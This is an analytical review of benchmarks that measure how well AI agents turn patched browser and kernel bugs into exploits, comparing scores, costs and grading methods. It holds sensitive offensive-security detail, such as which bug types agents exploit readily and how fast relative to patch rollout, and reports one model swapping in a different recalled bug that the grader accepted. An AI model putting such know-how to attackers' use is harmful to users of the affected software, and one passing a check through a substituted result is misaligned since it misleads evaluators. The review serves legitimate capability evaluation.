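ExploitGym gives this decision to model judges. Each judge is an agent that receives the full transcript, the task and the exploit files, and can investigate them over many steps. Wang and colleagues used two judges, one running on GPT-5.5 and the other on Claude Opus 4.6.

To validate the GPT-5.5 and Claude judges, two of the researchers independently labelled 59 successful transcripts from different agents and types of software, deciding whether each exploit reached and triggered the intended faulty code. They dropped one case that neither could decide, which left 30 exploits of the intended bug and 28 of other bugs. The GPT-5.5 judge agreed with the human label in all 58 cases and the Claude judge in 56. The Claude judge's two errors were to accept exploits of unrelated bugs as exploits of the intended one. The sample is small, so even a judge that made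 no errors on it could have a true error rate of about 5 per cent.

Both judges then scored the 313 flags captured by the five models that Anthropic did not run. They agreed on 294 (94 per cent), and people settled the other 19. But only the Claude judge scored Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic helped to run. Mythos Preview's score of 157 therefore depends on the judge that made errors in the validation, and errors of that kind would raise the score.

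The effect is probably small. Claude accepted 2 of the 28 unrelated exploits, or 7 per cent. If it accepted unrelated exploits at the same rate among Mythos Preview's flags, the 69 it rejected imply about 74 unrelated exploits in total, so about 5 of the 157 successes would be wrong. If the error rate were three times as high, about 19 would be wrong, and Mythos Preview would still be ahead of GPT-5.5 without them.

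Lee and Brumley argue against model judges in general. They say that a model judge adds errors that vary with the model and may reach different verdicts on the same submission, while a fixed check always gives the same result for the same submission and random values. Consistency matters most when developers also use a test to train models, because inconsistent rewards make learning less efficient. Lee and Brumley list K-REPRO among the tests that rely on a model judge, but Pu and colleagues describe a script and a manual review.

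Their objection has less force against ExploitGym, because its judge considers an agent's work only after the agent has captured the flag. A lenient judge can therefore credit an exploit of the wrong bug, but not a failed attempt. The judge checks whether the agent exploited the right bug, which ExploitBench's fixed rules may not establish for the higher tiers. A judge can also catch shortcuts that fixed rules miss because their designers did not foresee them.

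Anthropic relies more heavily on a model to grade its Windows results. Automatic checks establish that the machine crashed or that the user's privileges rose. Xiao and colleagues describe no comparison with the patched version of Windows. Instead, a model grader reads the transcript and source code and reruns the exploit to rule out crashes from other bugs and confirm that the exploit used the assigned one. This procedure is thorough, but they report no comparison of the grader's verdicts with those of human experts, so the evidence that Mythos Preview exploited the assigned bug is weaker for Windows than for Firefox.

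Model judges can also help improve fixed checks without deciding any scores. *CWE-bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can repair vulnerabilities, used panels of model judges to assess the repairs, and its developers reviewed cases in which the panel and the automatic check disagreed. They found and corrected mistakes by the judges, as well as checks that accepted incomplete repairs or assumed that a correct repair would look like the reference one. The published scores come only from the automatic checks.

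## How far do agents get with patched browser bugs?

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 patched bugs in Chrome's V8 engine. When Lee and Brumley published the test in May, none of the eight public models they tried had reached code execution in its main condition. On 20 newer V8 bugs, Astra scored 39 per cent. Both figures, and those for most of the other models below, come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 comes from LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results and lists this one as self-reported.

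| Model | ExploitBench (41 V8 bugs) | Newer V8 bugs, June–August 2026 (20 bugs) | SEC-bench Pro (183 bugs in V8 and SpiderMonkey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% (11.5% with fewer attempts cut off) | 79.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78% | — | — |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | — | — |

In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), each model makes five attempts at each ExploitBench bug. If any attempt reaches code execution, the model gets full credit for the bug. Otherwise it gets credit for the share of the 16 capabilities that its five attempts collectively reached. Astra got a perfect score even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, which means it reached code execution at least once on every bug.

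Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, instead plots the average share of capabilities per attempt, which would put Mythos Preview at about 60 per cent. For comparison with Astra, the number of bugs on which Mythos Preview reached each tier implies a best-of-three score of at most about 72 per cent by OpenAI's method. That upper limit assumes it earned every capability in each of those tiers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 have since passed that level.

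### Why Astra scored 100 per cent on one set and 39 on another

OpenAI warns that contamination may have inflated the perfect score. In one attempt, Astra failed to exploit its assigned bug, recalled a different V8 bug from 2024, and used that one to reach code execution. ExploitBench's grader appears to have accepted the result, which supports the suspicion that the benchmark's higher tiers do not require a submission to fail on the fixed build. OpenAI does not say how many of the 41 bugs this happened on.

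OpenAI responded with a newer set of 20 high-severity V8 bugs from 13 stable Chrome releases, all disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. But the fall from 100 to 39 per cent does not measure contamination, because OpenAI also changed several other things. The newer set gives credit only for code execution, not for partial progress. Its targets include official Chrome releases for Linux as well as V8 on its own, and OpenAI notes that some of the bugs may not allow code execution.

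The scoring also seems to differ. The newer scores of 39.0 and 5.5 per cent can't be shares of 20 bugs solved, because those would be multiples of 5 per cent. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI averaged over separate attempts instead of taking the best of five. If Astra succeeds in 39 per cent of single attempts, its best-of-five score could range from about 40 per cent, if it always solves the same bugs, to 92 per cent, if all the bugs are equally hard for it (1 − 0.61⁵ = 0.92). So the two results may be much closer than they look.

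OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also reports that the model found two zero-days during this test and used them in an exploit chain, so at least one exploit relied on more than the assigned bug.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 5.5 per cent understates its ability for a different reason, which OpenAI says is the 300-turn limit. The model scored 11.5 per cent at similar settings where it reached the limit less often, though Astra's score was still more than three times as high. The two models are much closer on SEC-bench Pro, where they only have to produce a proof of concept.

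All these figures are for Astra with its cyber safeguards relaxed. The default version completed 2.4 per cent of requests for demonstration exploits, compared with 92 per cent under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for approved security defenders.

Anthropic's recent models show a similar split between finding bugs and exploiting them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes it as better than Opus 4.8 at identifying vulnerabilities but substantially behind Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, at exploiting them. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi reads the card's charts as putting Opus 5 close to Mythos 5 on ExploitBench. On Firefox 147, another Anthropic browser test, Opus 5 had almost as many partial successes as Mythos 5, but its gain over Opus 4.8 in full successes was only about half as large. Anthropic has since reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially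 outperforms Opus 5 on both tests.

### Anthropic's Firefox test

The most detailed published account of agents working from browser patches is still the June 2026 study by Xiao and colleagues. They gave six Claude models 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, and turned off the safeguards on the public models. Mozilla had shipped the patches in February and March, and all of them had been public for at least 90 days.

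Each model first made three attempts to turn each patch into a PoC. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 2 of the 18 bugs, Opus 4.8 on 11 and Mythos Preview on 14. Mythos Preview's fastest PoC took about 12 minutes, and 13 of the 14 took no more than 40 minutes each, about half the time Opus 4.8 needed for its 11. The remaining one took roughly three hours. These times are again for the fastest successful attempt at each bug.

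In the 50-attempt consistency test, Mythos Preview produced a PoC every time for seven bugs, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one. Succeeding in all 50 attempts implies a true success rate above about 94 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, so an attacker with Mythos Preview would hardly ever need a second try for those seven bugs. Xiao and colleagues did not run this test for exploits, which are harder to produce, so the models' reliability there is unknown.

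The exploit stage was a separate test. Agents started it with the PoC from the fastest successful attempt and a new token allowance.

Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of the 14 bugs it had triggered, the first in just under an hour and all within roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built exploits for 2 of the 11 it had triggered. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each, and the remaining two models built none.

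Splitting the task this way probably helped the models. An agent that used most of its budget finding the crash still had a full budget for the exploit, and it started from a PoC that the grader had already confirmed. But a crash found quickly is not always the best one to build on, so choosing the fastest PoC may also have prevented some successes.

Xiao and colleagues say that Mythos Preview had its first exploit within an hour of Mozilla's patch, 18 days before the fixed version of Firefox was released. They ran the test months later, so this timeline is hypothetical. The comparison is still sound, because the median gap between fix and release for these bugs was 19 days, and even an attacker who needed the full 12 hours would have had more than two weeks left before the release.

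The sample is small, so 8 successes on 18 bugs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 25 to 66 per cent. Only one developer's models were tested. The target was the script engine running on its own, so in a real browser a working exploit would still be confined by the process sandbox.

### Where models stalled on V8

ExploitBench covers more bugs and more developers. The table counts the bugs on which each model reached a given stage in at least one of three attempts, in the main condition, where models receive no coaching.

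| Model | Triggered the bug | Primitives inside the heap sandbox | Primitives across the whole program | Code execution | Mean cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $203.93 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $29.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $35.45 |
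| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5.41 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6.49 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.81 |

The four cheapest models could trigger some bugs but rarely turned one into a primitive. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 built primitives on 10 to 16 bugs, but the heap sandbox stopped them almost every time. GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox on two bugs. On one of them it also redirected the program to an address the grader chose, which left it one capability short of code execution.

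Mythos Preview built primitives inside the sandbox on 35 bugs, escaped the sandbox on 21 of them, and reached code execution on 18 of those 21. Lee and Brumley write that the model meets no boundary on the scale, but they calculate this only from the 21 bugs on which it had already escaped. Across all 35, it failed to escape 40 per cent of the time. The sandbox was the largest obstacle for Mythos Preview, as it was for the public models, though it stopped Mythos Preview far less often.

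Some of Mythos Preview's exploits surprised specialists. The publicly known exploits for one bug worked only some of the time, by chance. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) reports that the model built one that worked almost every time. Lee and the person who wrote the original public exploit had privately discussed the same approach and dismissed it as too complex. In at least one attempt, Astra failed on the same bug and switched to another. For one bug, Mythos Preview also wrote the first exploit that runs on standard PC processors, according to Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley works.

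Accounts conflict over who ran the tests. Lee and Brumley state that Anthropic supplied credits but took no part in the measurements. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say that the company ran all the Claude models itself and passed the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Mythos Preview's lead rests entirely on the Claude runs. Lee and Brumley have published transcripts only for the public models, so outsiders cannot check the rest.

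### WebAssembly bugs and compiler bugs

The public models' success depended largely on the kind of bug. They succeeded mostly on type-confusion bugs in WebAssembly, a format that lets web pages run code compiled from languages such as C. In a type confusion, the engine treats one kind of data as another. Several public models built primitives from such bugs, but none did so from a bug in the compiler that speeds up ordinary scripts.

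Lee and Brumley attribute the difference to what an agent has to keep in mind. WebAssembly has few types, the relevant code sits close together, and the route from the flaw to a first primitive is short and well documented. A compiler bug may appear only when several optimisation steps run in a particular order, and whether an attacker can reach it depends on when the engine compiles a function. Compiler bugs also seldom cause a crash, which makes them harder for an agent to confirm.

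Defenders can use this pattern to judge risk by the type of bug a patch fixes. In early 2026, an attacker with a public model and a V8 patch had a reasonable chance of producing a crash and a first primitive if the patch fixed a WebAssembly type confusion, but very little chance if it fixed a compiler bug.

Lee and Brumley argue that bug type largely stops mattering once a model is strong enough. Of Mythos Preview's 18 successes, 6 were WebAssembly type confusions and 3 were in what they call the compiler family. They don't state how many bugs of each type the set contains, but judging by the number of runs in each category, there are about 15 WebAssembly bugs and 9 compiler bugs. On that estimate, the model solved about 40 per cent of the WebAssembly bugs and a third of the compiler bugs, which fits their argument.

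The other 9 successes came from a group of older bugs that Lee and Brumley label only by age, so half of the model's successes can't be sorted by bug type. A model is also most likely to have read about old bugs. At least one bug, the one with the unusually reliable exploit, has a 2023 identifier, although Lee and Brumley describe every bug in the set as reported in 2024 or later.

### Coaching, tools and cost

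Some models stopped well before they ran out of turns. To see how much this affected the scores, Lee and Brumley repeated the whole test with automatic coaching. The test software sent a message to any model that had gone 50 turns without submitting anything, had used three-quarters of its turns, or tried to stop early.

Coaching helped GPT-5.5 most. It built primitives inside the heap sandbox on 22 bugs with coaching and 13 without, so its main score partly reflects submitting too little or giving up too soon. Kimi K2.6 rose from no bugs to three at the same stage. Coaching didn't help GPT-5.5 escape the sandbox, which it did on one bug with coaching and two without. Opus 4.7 escaped the sandbox once.

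Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 bugs to 8 with coaching. Lee and Brumley count this as harm from coaching, but the coached attempts also had about three times as many service failures, which ended them early. Even at the easiest stage, reaching the patched code, Gemini fell from 40 bugs to 29, so interrupted attempts probably account for much of the decline.

With coaching, Mythos Preview got past the sandbox on 27 bugs instead of 21 but reached code execution on 16 instead of 18. The drop from 18 to 16 could easily be chance, because the model typically reached code execution in two of three attempts on the bugs it solved. Its average cost per attempt rose from $204 to $299 with coaching.

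The public leaderboard for Lee and Brumley's test lists 21 solved bugs for Mythos Preview. Cheng and colleagues give the same figure and explain that it combines the results with and without coaching, so a bug counts as solved if any of six attempts succeeded. The totals imply that the model solved 13 bugs in both conditions, 5 only without coaching and 3 only with it.

OpenAI's command-line tool, Codex, had a clearer effect, though Lee and Brumley tested it only with GPT-5.5. Codex cut the average cost per attempt from $51 to $10, partly because it tends to end attempts early. With it, GPT-5.5 built primitives inside the heap sandbox on 20 bugs and reached code execution on one, at turn 165 and a cost of $17.80. In the main condition, GPT-5.5 had come within one capability of the top on that same bug. Mythos Preview solved it in all three attempts, at a median cost of $43.

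The 123 Codex attempts cost about $1,230 in total and produced one success. Mythos Preview cost about $1,400 per success in the main condition, so on these figures the stronger model could exploit more bugs, but at a similar cost per exploit.

The leaderboard and Bugcrowd now credit GPT-5.5 with code execution on two bugs. Bugcrowd also states that the model bypassed the V8 sandbox about half the time, but in the paper it did so on one or two of 41 bugs in every condition. It built primitives while still inside the sandbox on about half the bugs, 20 with Codex and 22 with coaching, which matches Bugcrowd's figure.

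Lee and Brumley conclude that the public models lacked ability, not time, because failed attempts ended at widely varying points instead of clustering at the 300-turn limit. They also say that each step takes about ten times as many turns as the one before, but their own timings don't support this. Mythos Preview took an average of 139 turns to get its first primitive inside the sandbox and 206 to get its first one outside, only about one and a half times as many. Since 206 turns is two-thirds of the limit, a somewhat slower model would often have run out. GPT-5.6 Sol's score doubled when fewer attempts hit the limit, which also suggests that the limit held models back. For the models of May 2026, lack of ability still looks like the right explanation for failures to escape the sandbox, since neither coaching nor Codex got GPT-5.5 out more often.

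### Comparing the Firefox and V8 results

Mythos Preview exploited 8 of 18 Firefox bugs and 18 of 41 V8 bugs, or 44 per cent of each. The match is a coincidence, because the two tests differ in ways that raise and lower the score by unknown amounts.

V8 was the harder target in one important respect, since its heap sandbox was on and Xiao and colleagues describe no equivalent barrier in Firefox's engine. The V8 agents also had to go from patch to exploit in a single run of 300 turns, while the Firefox agents had a separate budget for each half of the work. ExploitBench also counts a narrower range of outcomes as code execution.

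Other differences favour the V8 agents. Lee and Brumley left the developers' regression tests in the patches, while Xiao and colleagues removed them. Xiao and colleagues also required each Firefox exploit to fail on the fixed build, which ruled out the kind of substitution that Astra made. They used 2026 security patches from two consecutive releases, whereas Lee and Brumley took their bugs from a public list called the V8 Exploit Tracker, and many of those had been public for a year or more.

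The comparison is even harder because Xiao and colleagues do not specify whether the Firefox exploits ran against ordinary builds or builds with the memory checks that normally stop an exploit. They describe only the builds with these checks.

The gaps between models can be compared within each test. In Firefox, Opus 4.8 triggered 11 bugs to Mythos Preview's 14 but built a quarter as many exploits. In V8, GPT-5.5 triggered 27 bugs to Mythos Preview's 37, but in the main condition it reached code execution on none, while Mythos Preview did so on 18. Both studies found that models with similar skill at triggering bugs could differ widely in how well they exploited them. OpenAI's September results show the same pattern. Astra was 6 percentage points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at producing PoCs, and more than three times as successful at code execution on the newest bugs.

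## How far do agents get with patched kernel bugs?

Agents that work from kernel patches can often crash the system, but few have gained control of it. In Anthropic's June 2026 test, Claude Mythos Preview used 18 of 21 patched bugs to crash Windows and 8 to gain full privileges. Three other models each used 13 to 15 to crash it but never gained full privileges. Agents have generally done better on Linux, but the Linux and Windows tests differ too much for their scores to show which system is harder to attack.

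### Why kernels are harder to test on

All parts of a kernel share one memory, and every running program affects what is in it. When a bug damages that memory, the effect depends on what the kernel has stored nearby, which an ordinary user can't see. If a bug depends on timing, the same program may trigger it on one run and not on the next, so an agent can't easily tell whether its approach is wrong or the timing was off. *SyzHarness* (2026) presents a system in which a language model does preparatory work for an automated input generator. It cites both problems to explain why language models on their own often fail to reproduce kernel bugs from patches, along with rare threshold values and unusually large inputs.

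Kernel crashes give agents poor feedback. A crash stops the whole machine, so the agent has to restart it and repeat the setup, and the crash report shows where the damage was detected, not its cause. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, collected 48 crashes caused by ten known Windows bugs. Sorting them by the sequence of functions that had been running gave 20 groups, so a single bug often produced crashes that looked unrelated.

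To grade each PoC, Kim and colleagues rerun it on four fresh pairs of virtual machines. In each pair, one machine runs the attacked kernel and the other records any crash. Two of the pairs normally run with a Windows checking tool that exposes memory errors immediately. The other two run without it because it changes the timing and memory layout that some crashes depend on.

On Windows, agents also have to work without source code. *Patch2Vuln* (2026) tested an agent on machine code alone, using updates to ordinary Linux packages. Given comparisons of the old and new versions, the agent located the security fix in 10 of 20 updates. Kim and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol search Windows components for bugs with and without tools for reading machine code. It reported 37 per cent fewer distinct bugs without debug symbols and 67 per cent fewer without a disassembler, which translates machine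 code into a readable form. Losing these tools would probably matter less in an n-day test, because a diff shows the agent which functions to read.

Windows tests are also harder for outsiders to repeat. Jang and colleagues can't distribute the copies of Windows that KEX-bench runs on, so they publish scripts that licensed users can run to build their own.

### Triggering Linux bugs from the fix

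Before K-REPRO, there was little evidence that language models could do this work on a kernel. Pu and colleagues point to the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for automated security systems run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Only one team solved the Linux kernel challenge in the semi-final, and the organisers left kernels out of the final.

K-REPRO, published in February 2026, ran on two OpenAI models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max at extra-high reasoning triggered 56 of the 100 Linux bugs (64 with repeats), and GPT-5.1 Codex at medium reasoning triggered 47. The average attempt cost $4.02 and took 19 minutes with Codex Max, compared with $4.66 and 34 minutes with Codex. Including failed attempts, each bug triggered in the main run cost about $7 with Codex Max and $10 with Codex.

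Older automated methods are much slower. Pu and colleagues compared K-REPRO with SyzDirect, a program that generates many inputs and steers them towards the code a patch changed. They took 100 Linux bugs that SyzDirect's developers had used and could rebuild 85 of them. K-REPRO triggered 57 of those 85, and SyzDirect had triggered 42 of the original 100. The different totals favour K-REPRO, but it would still lead if all 15 missing bugs counted as failures. SyzDirect also had ten runs at each bug. Successful attempts took K-REPRO an average of 17 minutes and SyzDirect almost 12 hours.

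K-REPRO's success depended strongly on the kind of bug. The stronger set-up triggered 49 of 76 bugs that did not depend on timing, but only 7 of 24 that did. It also did better on bugs where the kernel reads or writes past the end of a block of memory (14 of 16) than on bugs where it uses or frees memory it has already freed (42 of 82). Many bugs of the second kind also depend on timing, but the difference remains without the timing-dependent bugs (13 of 15 against 36 of 60). To trigger the second kind, an agent has to work out when different parts of the kernel create, use and discard the same object, and the patch may show only one of those moments. The part of the kernel that contained the bug made no clear difference.

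Agents rarely failed because they couldn't reach the faulty code. In 29 of the stronger set-up's 44 failures, the agent had set breakpoints in the kernel, and in all 29 the kernel reached at least one of them. Removing the debugger lowered the stronger set-up's score by one percentage point and left the weaker one's unchanged. Agents mostly used the debugger to confirm what they already believed, and it seldom led them to correct a mistaken explanation of the bug.

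Agents failed on the hardest bugs mainly because they misunderstood what caused them. Pu and colleagues examined 10 bugs that no configuration had triggered, excluding failures caused by the test environment. The agents misunderstood the cause of 8 and could not hit the short time window required to trigger the other 2. For one of the 8, the patch and its message both mentioned one type of kernel object, so the agents tried to corrupt that type. The bug corrupted a related type that neither mentioned.

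Whether an agent finds the right explanation also depends partly on chance. One bug was triggered only by the stronger model with shortened instructions, because in that run it happened to read underlying code that the other runs had skipped. Overall, though, the shortened instructions lowered the score from 56 to 50.

### From a crash to a primitive

K-REPRO stops at a crash. KEX-bench, published in September 2026, starts from the same kind of material but requires an exploit primitive. Each Linux task requires one of four: revealing where the kernel sits in memory, redirecting the kernel to an address chosen by the grader, reading a particular piece of data, or overwriting a particular piece of data. Every Windows task requires the agent to write a chosen value to a chosen address, which Jang and colleagues describe as a common way to get from a kernel bug to higher privileges.

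They paired three agent programs (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode) with eight models. The table shows the six pairings that built at least one primitive without a PoC.

| Agent program and model | Linux: crashed, no PoC (of 25) | Linux: primitive, no PoC | Linux: primitive, with PoC | Windows: crashed, no PoC (of 20) | Windows: primitive, no PoC | Windows: primitive, with PoC |
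|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 21 | 14 | 23 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 7 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 17 | 5 | 12 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| OpenCode, Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 17 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 Mini | 6 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The best pairing, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, solved 14 of 25 Linux tasks and 1 of 20 Windows tasks without a PoC. With a PoC, it solved 31 of the 45 tasks. Each figure comes from a single attempt per task, so differences of one or two tasks between pairings mean little.

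As with browser bugs, models that trigger similar numbers of kernel bugs can differ widely in how many primitives they build. Opus 4.6 crashed the kernel on 21 Linux tasks and built primitives on 14. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex each crashed it on 17 but built primitives on only 5 and 3, respectively. Across all 11 pairings, agents crashed Linux in 101 of 275 attempts and built the required primitive in 34. On Windows, they crashed the kernel in 18 of 220 attempts and built the primitive in 3.

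To build a primitive, an agent has to damage the right part of the kernel's memory without crashing the system before it can use the result. Agents did worse on tasks that require more care with memory. Without a PoC, they succeeded in 13 of 66 attempts to redirect the kernel, but in only 12 of 110 attempts to read or overwrite a particular piece of data, which requires leaving the surrounding memory usable. The comparison is rough because the tasks use different bugs. For one Linux bug, agents reproduced the fault but never got the required address, even with a PoC, because they couldn't keep the damaged memory stable.

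How much a PoC helps depends on the model. With a PoC, Opus 4.6 solved 23 of 25 Linux tasks, so a better starting point could fix most of its earlier failures. GPT-5.4 solved only 12, and a PoC didn't help the weakest models much. On Windows, no pairing solved more than 8 of 20 tasks even with a PoC. According to Jang and colleagues, the tasks agents solved most often had a short route from the flaw to a direct write, while the unsolved ones needed precise control of memory layout, exact timing or several preparatory steps.

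The agent program can matter almost as much as the model. With a PoC, Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 Linux tasks in Claude Code and 10 in OpenCode, with the same instructions, tools and limits. On the ten tasks that only Claude Code solved, OpenCode made twice as many tool calls as Claude Code but submitted a final answer for checking on only half of the tasks, and it reached the limit on six. Claude Code's advantage did not extend to Windows, where the two programs were about equal.

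### Full control of Linux

An attacker with a primitive still has work to do before controlling the machine. Opus 4.6 built the required primitive on 14 Linux tasks without a PoC, but *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the model had a near-zero success rate at developing complete exploits by itself in Anthropic's internal tests. Those tests also covered other software, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

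An article Anthropic published in April 2026, when it announced Mythos Preview, describes a test on Linux. The researchers gave the model a list of 100 memory bugs reported in the Linux kernel in 2024 and 2025 and asked it to pick out those that looked exploitable. It chose 40. They then asked it to write an exploit for each that would raise an ordinary user's privileges, and more than half of the attempts succeeded, with no human help after the first instruction.

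The result is impressive but hard to compare with the others. "More than half" of 40 means at least 21 bugs, which is 53 per cent of those the model chose but only 21 per cent of the original list. Nobody tried the other 60, so it isn't known whether the model was right to reject them. The instructions also let the model use additional bugs where one was not enough, and one of the two exploits that Carlini and colleagues describe relies on a second, independent bug. They spent several days checking those two exploits by hand but do not explain how they graded the rest.

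Carlini and colleagues chose the two examples to show the model at its best. The model wrote one exploit in half a day for under $1,000, starting from a report by an automated testing service. Both exploits need a network-administration permission that most hardened machines don't grant. The model may have read about these bugs in training, but the researchers doubt that this explains the results because the model has written equally sophisticated exploits for unknown bugs.

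### Full control of Windows

Anthropic's Windows test in June was more tightly controlled. Xiao and colleagues used a fixed set of 21 bugs that Microsoft had patched in January and February 2026, after the knowledge cutoffs of all the models they tested.

Mythos Preview crashed the system through 18 of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.8 through 15, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 through 13 each. Mythos Preview produced its first crash in 31 minutes and all 18 within six hours, for about $2,200. That is about $120 per bug triggered, compared with $7 for K-REPRO, but the targets, models and number of attempts all differ.

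Only Mythos Preview went on to gain full privileges, succeeding with 8 of the 21 bugs at a total cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 per success. That total probably includes the failures, since it works out to about $250 for each of the 63 attempts, close to the model's average of $204 on V8. The slowest of the eight exploits took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). With only 21 bugs, the results are compatible with a true success rate from about 21 to 59 per cent.

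Opus 4.8 came closest of the others. In several attempts it could read and write kernel memory at will and had located the kernel, but it could not combine these abilities into an exploit. These attempts counted as failures, although they achieved at least as much as a KEX-bench Windows task requires. A test that required only these primitives would have made the two models look closer in ability than they are.

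Xiao and colleagues compare these times with Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that updates an organisation's computers in stages. It typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of machines, and it forces a restart on day 11. Xiao and colleagues conclude that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any machine had received the patch. Their figures don't establish this, because they don't include when the first machines receive it, but they do support the claim that an attacker would have been ready days before most machines were protected.

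They also claim that one person can now turn a month's patches into working exploits in "a single afternoon". This needs qualification, because the 21 bugs came from two months of patches and were all of one kind, and 13 of them yielded no exploit. The times are again for the fastest of three attempts on each bug. But the basic point still holds, because a few thousand dollars bought results that would otherwise have required scarce specialists.

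### Why the Windows scores differ so much

On Windows bugs without a PoC, the best pairing in KEX-bench built a primitive for 1 of 20, while Mythos Preview gained full privileges through 8 of 21 in Anthropic's test. The required result can't explain the difference, because full privileges are harder to gain than a primitive. Prior knowledge of the bugs can't explain it either, because it would have raised the KEX-bench score. The Windows bugs in KEX-bench date from 2021 to 2025, and some of the models had probably read about them.

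Much of the difference in control comes from the model. Jang and colleagues did not test Mythos Preview, and every other model in Anthropic's test also failed to gain full privileges. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which draws on about fifteen cyber benchmarks, similarly estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, based mostly on evidence from exploit development. Epoch AI is less sure that the model was much better than its predecessors at finding bugs. The Windows crash counts fit this pattern, since Opus 4.8 was only three bugs behind Mythos Preview.

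Both tests included Sonnet 4.6, so the model does not explain the difference in crashes. It crashed Windows through 13 of 21 bugs in Anthropic's test, but only 1 of 20 in KEX-bench with each of two agent programs. Anthropic made three attempts at each bug, which accounts for part of the difference, but at a rate of 1 in 20 per attempt, three attempts would crash Windows through only about 3 of 21 bugs.

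The configuration of the machines probably accounts for more. Anthropic's Windows machines were set to crash at the first memory error, and Jang and colleagues describe no such setting for theirs. Xiao and colleagues do not say whether they kept the setting on when they tested for full privileges. If they did, the exploits would have been harder to complete, and the figure of 8 would understate what the model could do on an ordinary machine.

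The two Windows tests also gave agents different tools. In KEX-bench, Jang and colleagues gave agents a live kernel debugger but disabled their normal command line and file editing. Anthropic's agents had a command line and a text editor, but Xiao and colleagues mention no live debugger. K-REPRO's results suggest that a debugger makes little difference to triggering a bug, at least on Linux. It may matter more for building a primitive, where the agent has to know exactly what is in memory, but neither Windows test measured this.

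KEX-bench's limit of 300 calls per attempt seems to matter little for the weaker models. Even with a PoC, only 29 of the 187 failed Windows attempts came within a tenth of the limit. Most agents had run out of ideas or stopped early. A stronger model may make better use of a higher limit. Kim and colleagues gave each agent 3 million output tokens to search for Windows kernel bugs, and GPT-6 Sol found 43 new ones in the last million, almost twice as many as in the million before. Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found only one and two more, respectively, in that last million. If building exploits follows the same pattern, a limit of 300 calls would hold back a model like Mythos Preview far more than it held back Opus 4.6.

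### Newer models

Anthropic, as quoted by Epoch AI, says that Mythos 5 scores only modestly above Mythos Preview on tests of skills such as exploit development. Mythos Preview's kernel results were therefore probably still close to the best Anthropic could achieve in June 2026. GPT-6 Astra's gains on V8 suggest that a newer model could do better on kernels too, but browser results are weak evidence for this because the same model can perform very differently even on two kernel tests.

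Kim and colleagues, some of whom also worked on KEX-bench, tested several newer models on 12 components of the Windows kernel. The agents received only the machine code and tools to analyse and run it, with no patch, advisory or bug description. The strongest closed models found between 25 and 116 distinct bugs each, and the three open-weight models found 13 to 19. Every counted bug came with a PoC that reproduced the crash on a fresh machine. In KEX-bench, agents given a patch had crashed Windows in only 18 of 220 attempts.

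This is strong evidence that newer models can trigger Windows kernel bugs, but Kim and colleagues did not ask for exploits. They accepted bugs that only crash the system, and a language model estimated the value of each from the agent's written analysis and the crash records. The results therefore do not show whether GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 could turn more of these crashes into control of the system than Mythos Preview did.

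## Do these tests reach a full exploit chain?

ExploitBench, ExploitGym, KEX-bench, K-REPRO and Anthropic's Firefox and Windows tests each cover part of an attack. None requires an agent to start from a web page and finish in control of the computer. Published results can give the opposite impression because researchers use "chain" for three achievements that differ greatly in difficulty.

### Three achievements called a chain

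Lee and Brumley write that their V8 test allows "complete exploit chains", by which they mean a series of primitives from a single bug, all within the process that runs the script engine.

Xiao and colleagues call Mythos Preview's eight Windows results "full exploit chains." The agent starts as an ordinary user who can already run programs on the machine and ends with full system privileges. An attacker with a stolen staff account could use such an exploit immediately, but one with only a malicious web page would first need a way to get code onto the machine, which the test doesn't cover.

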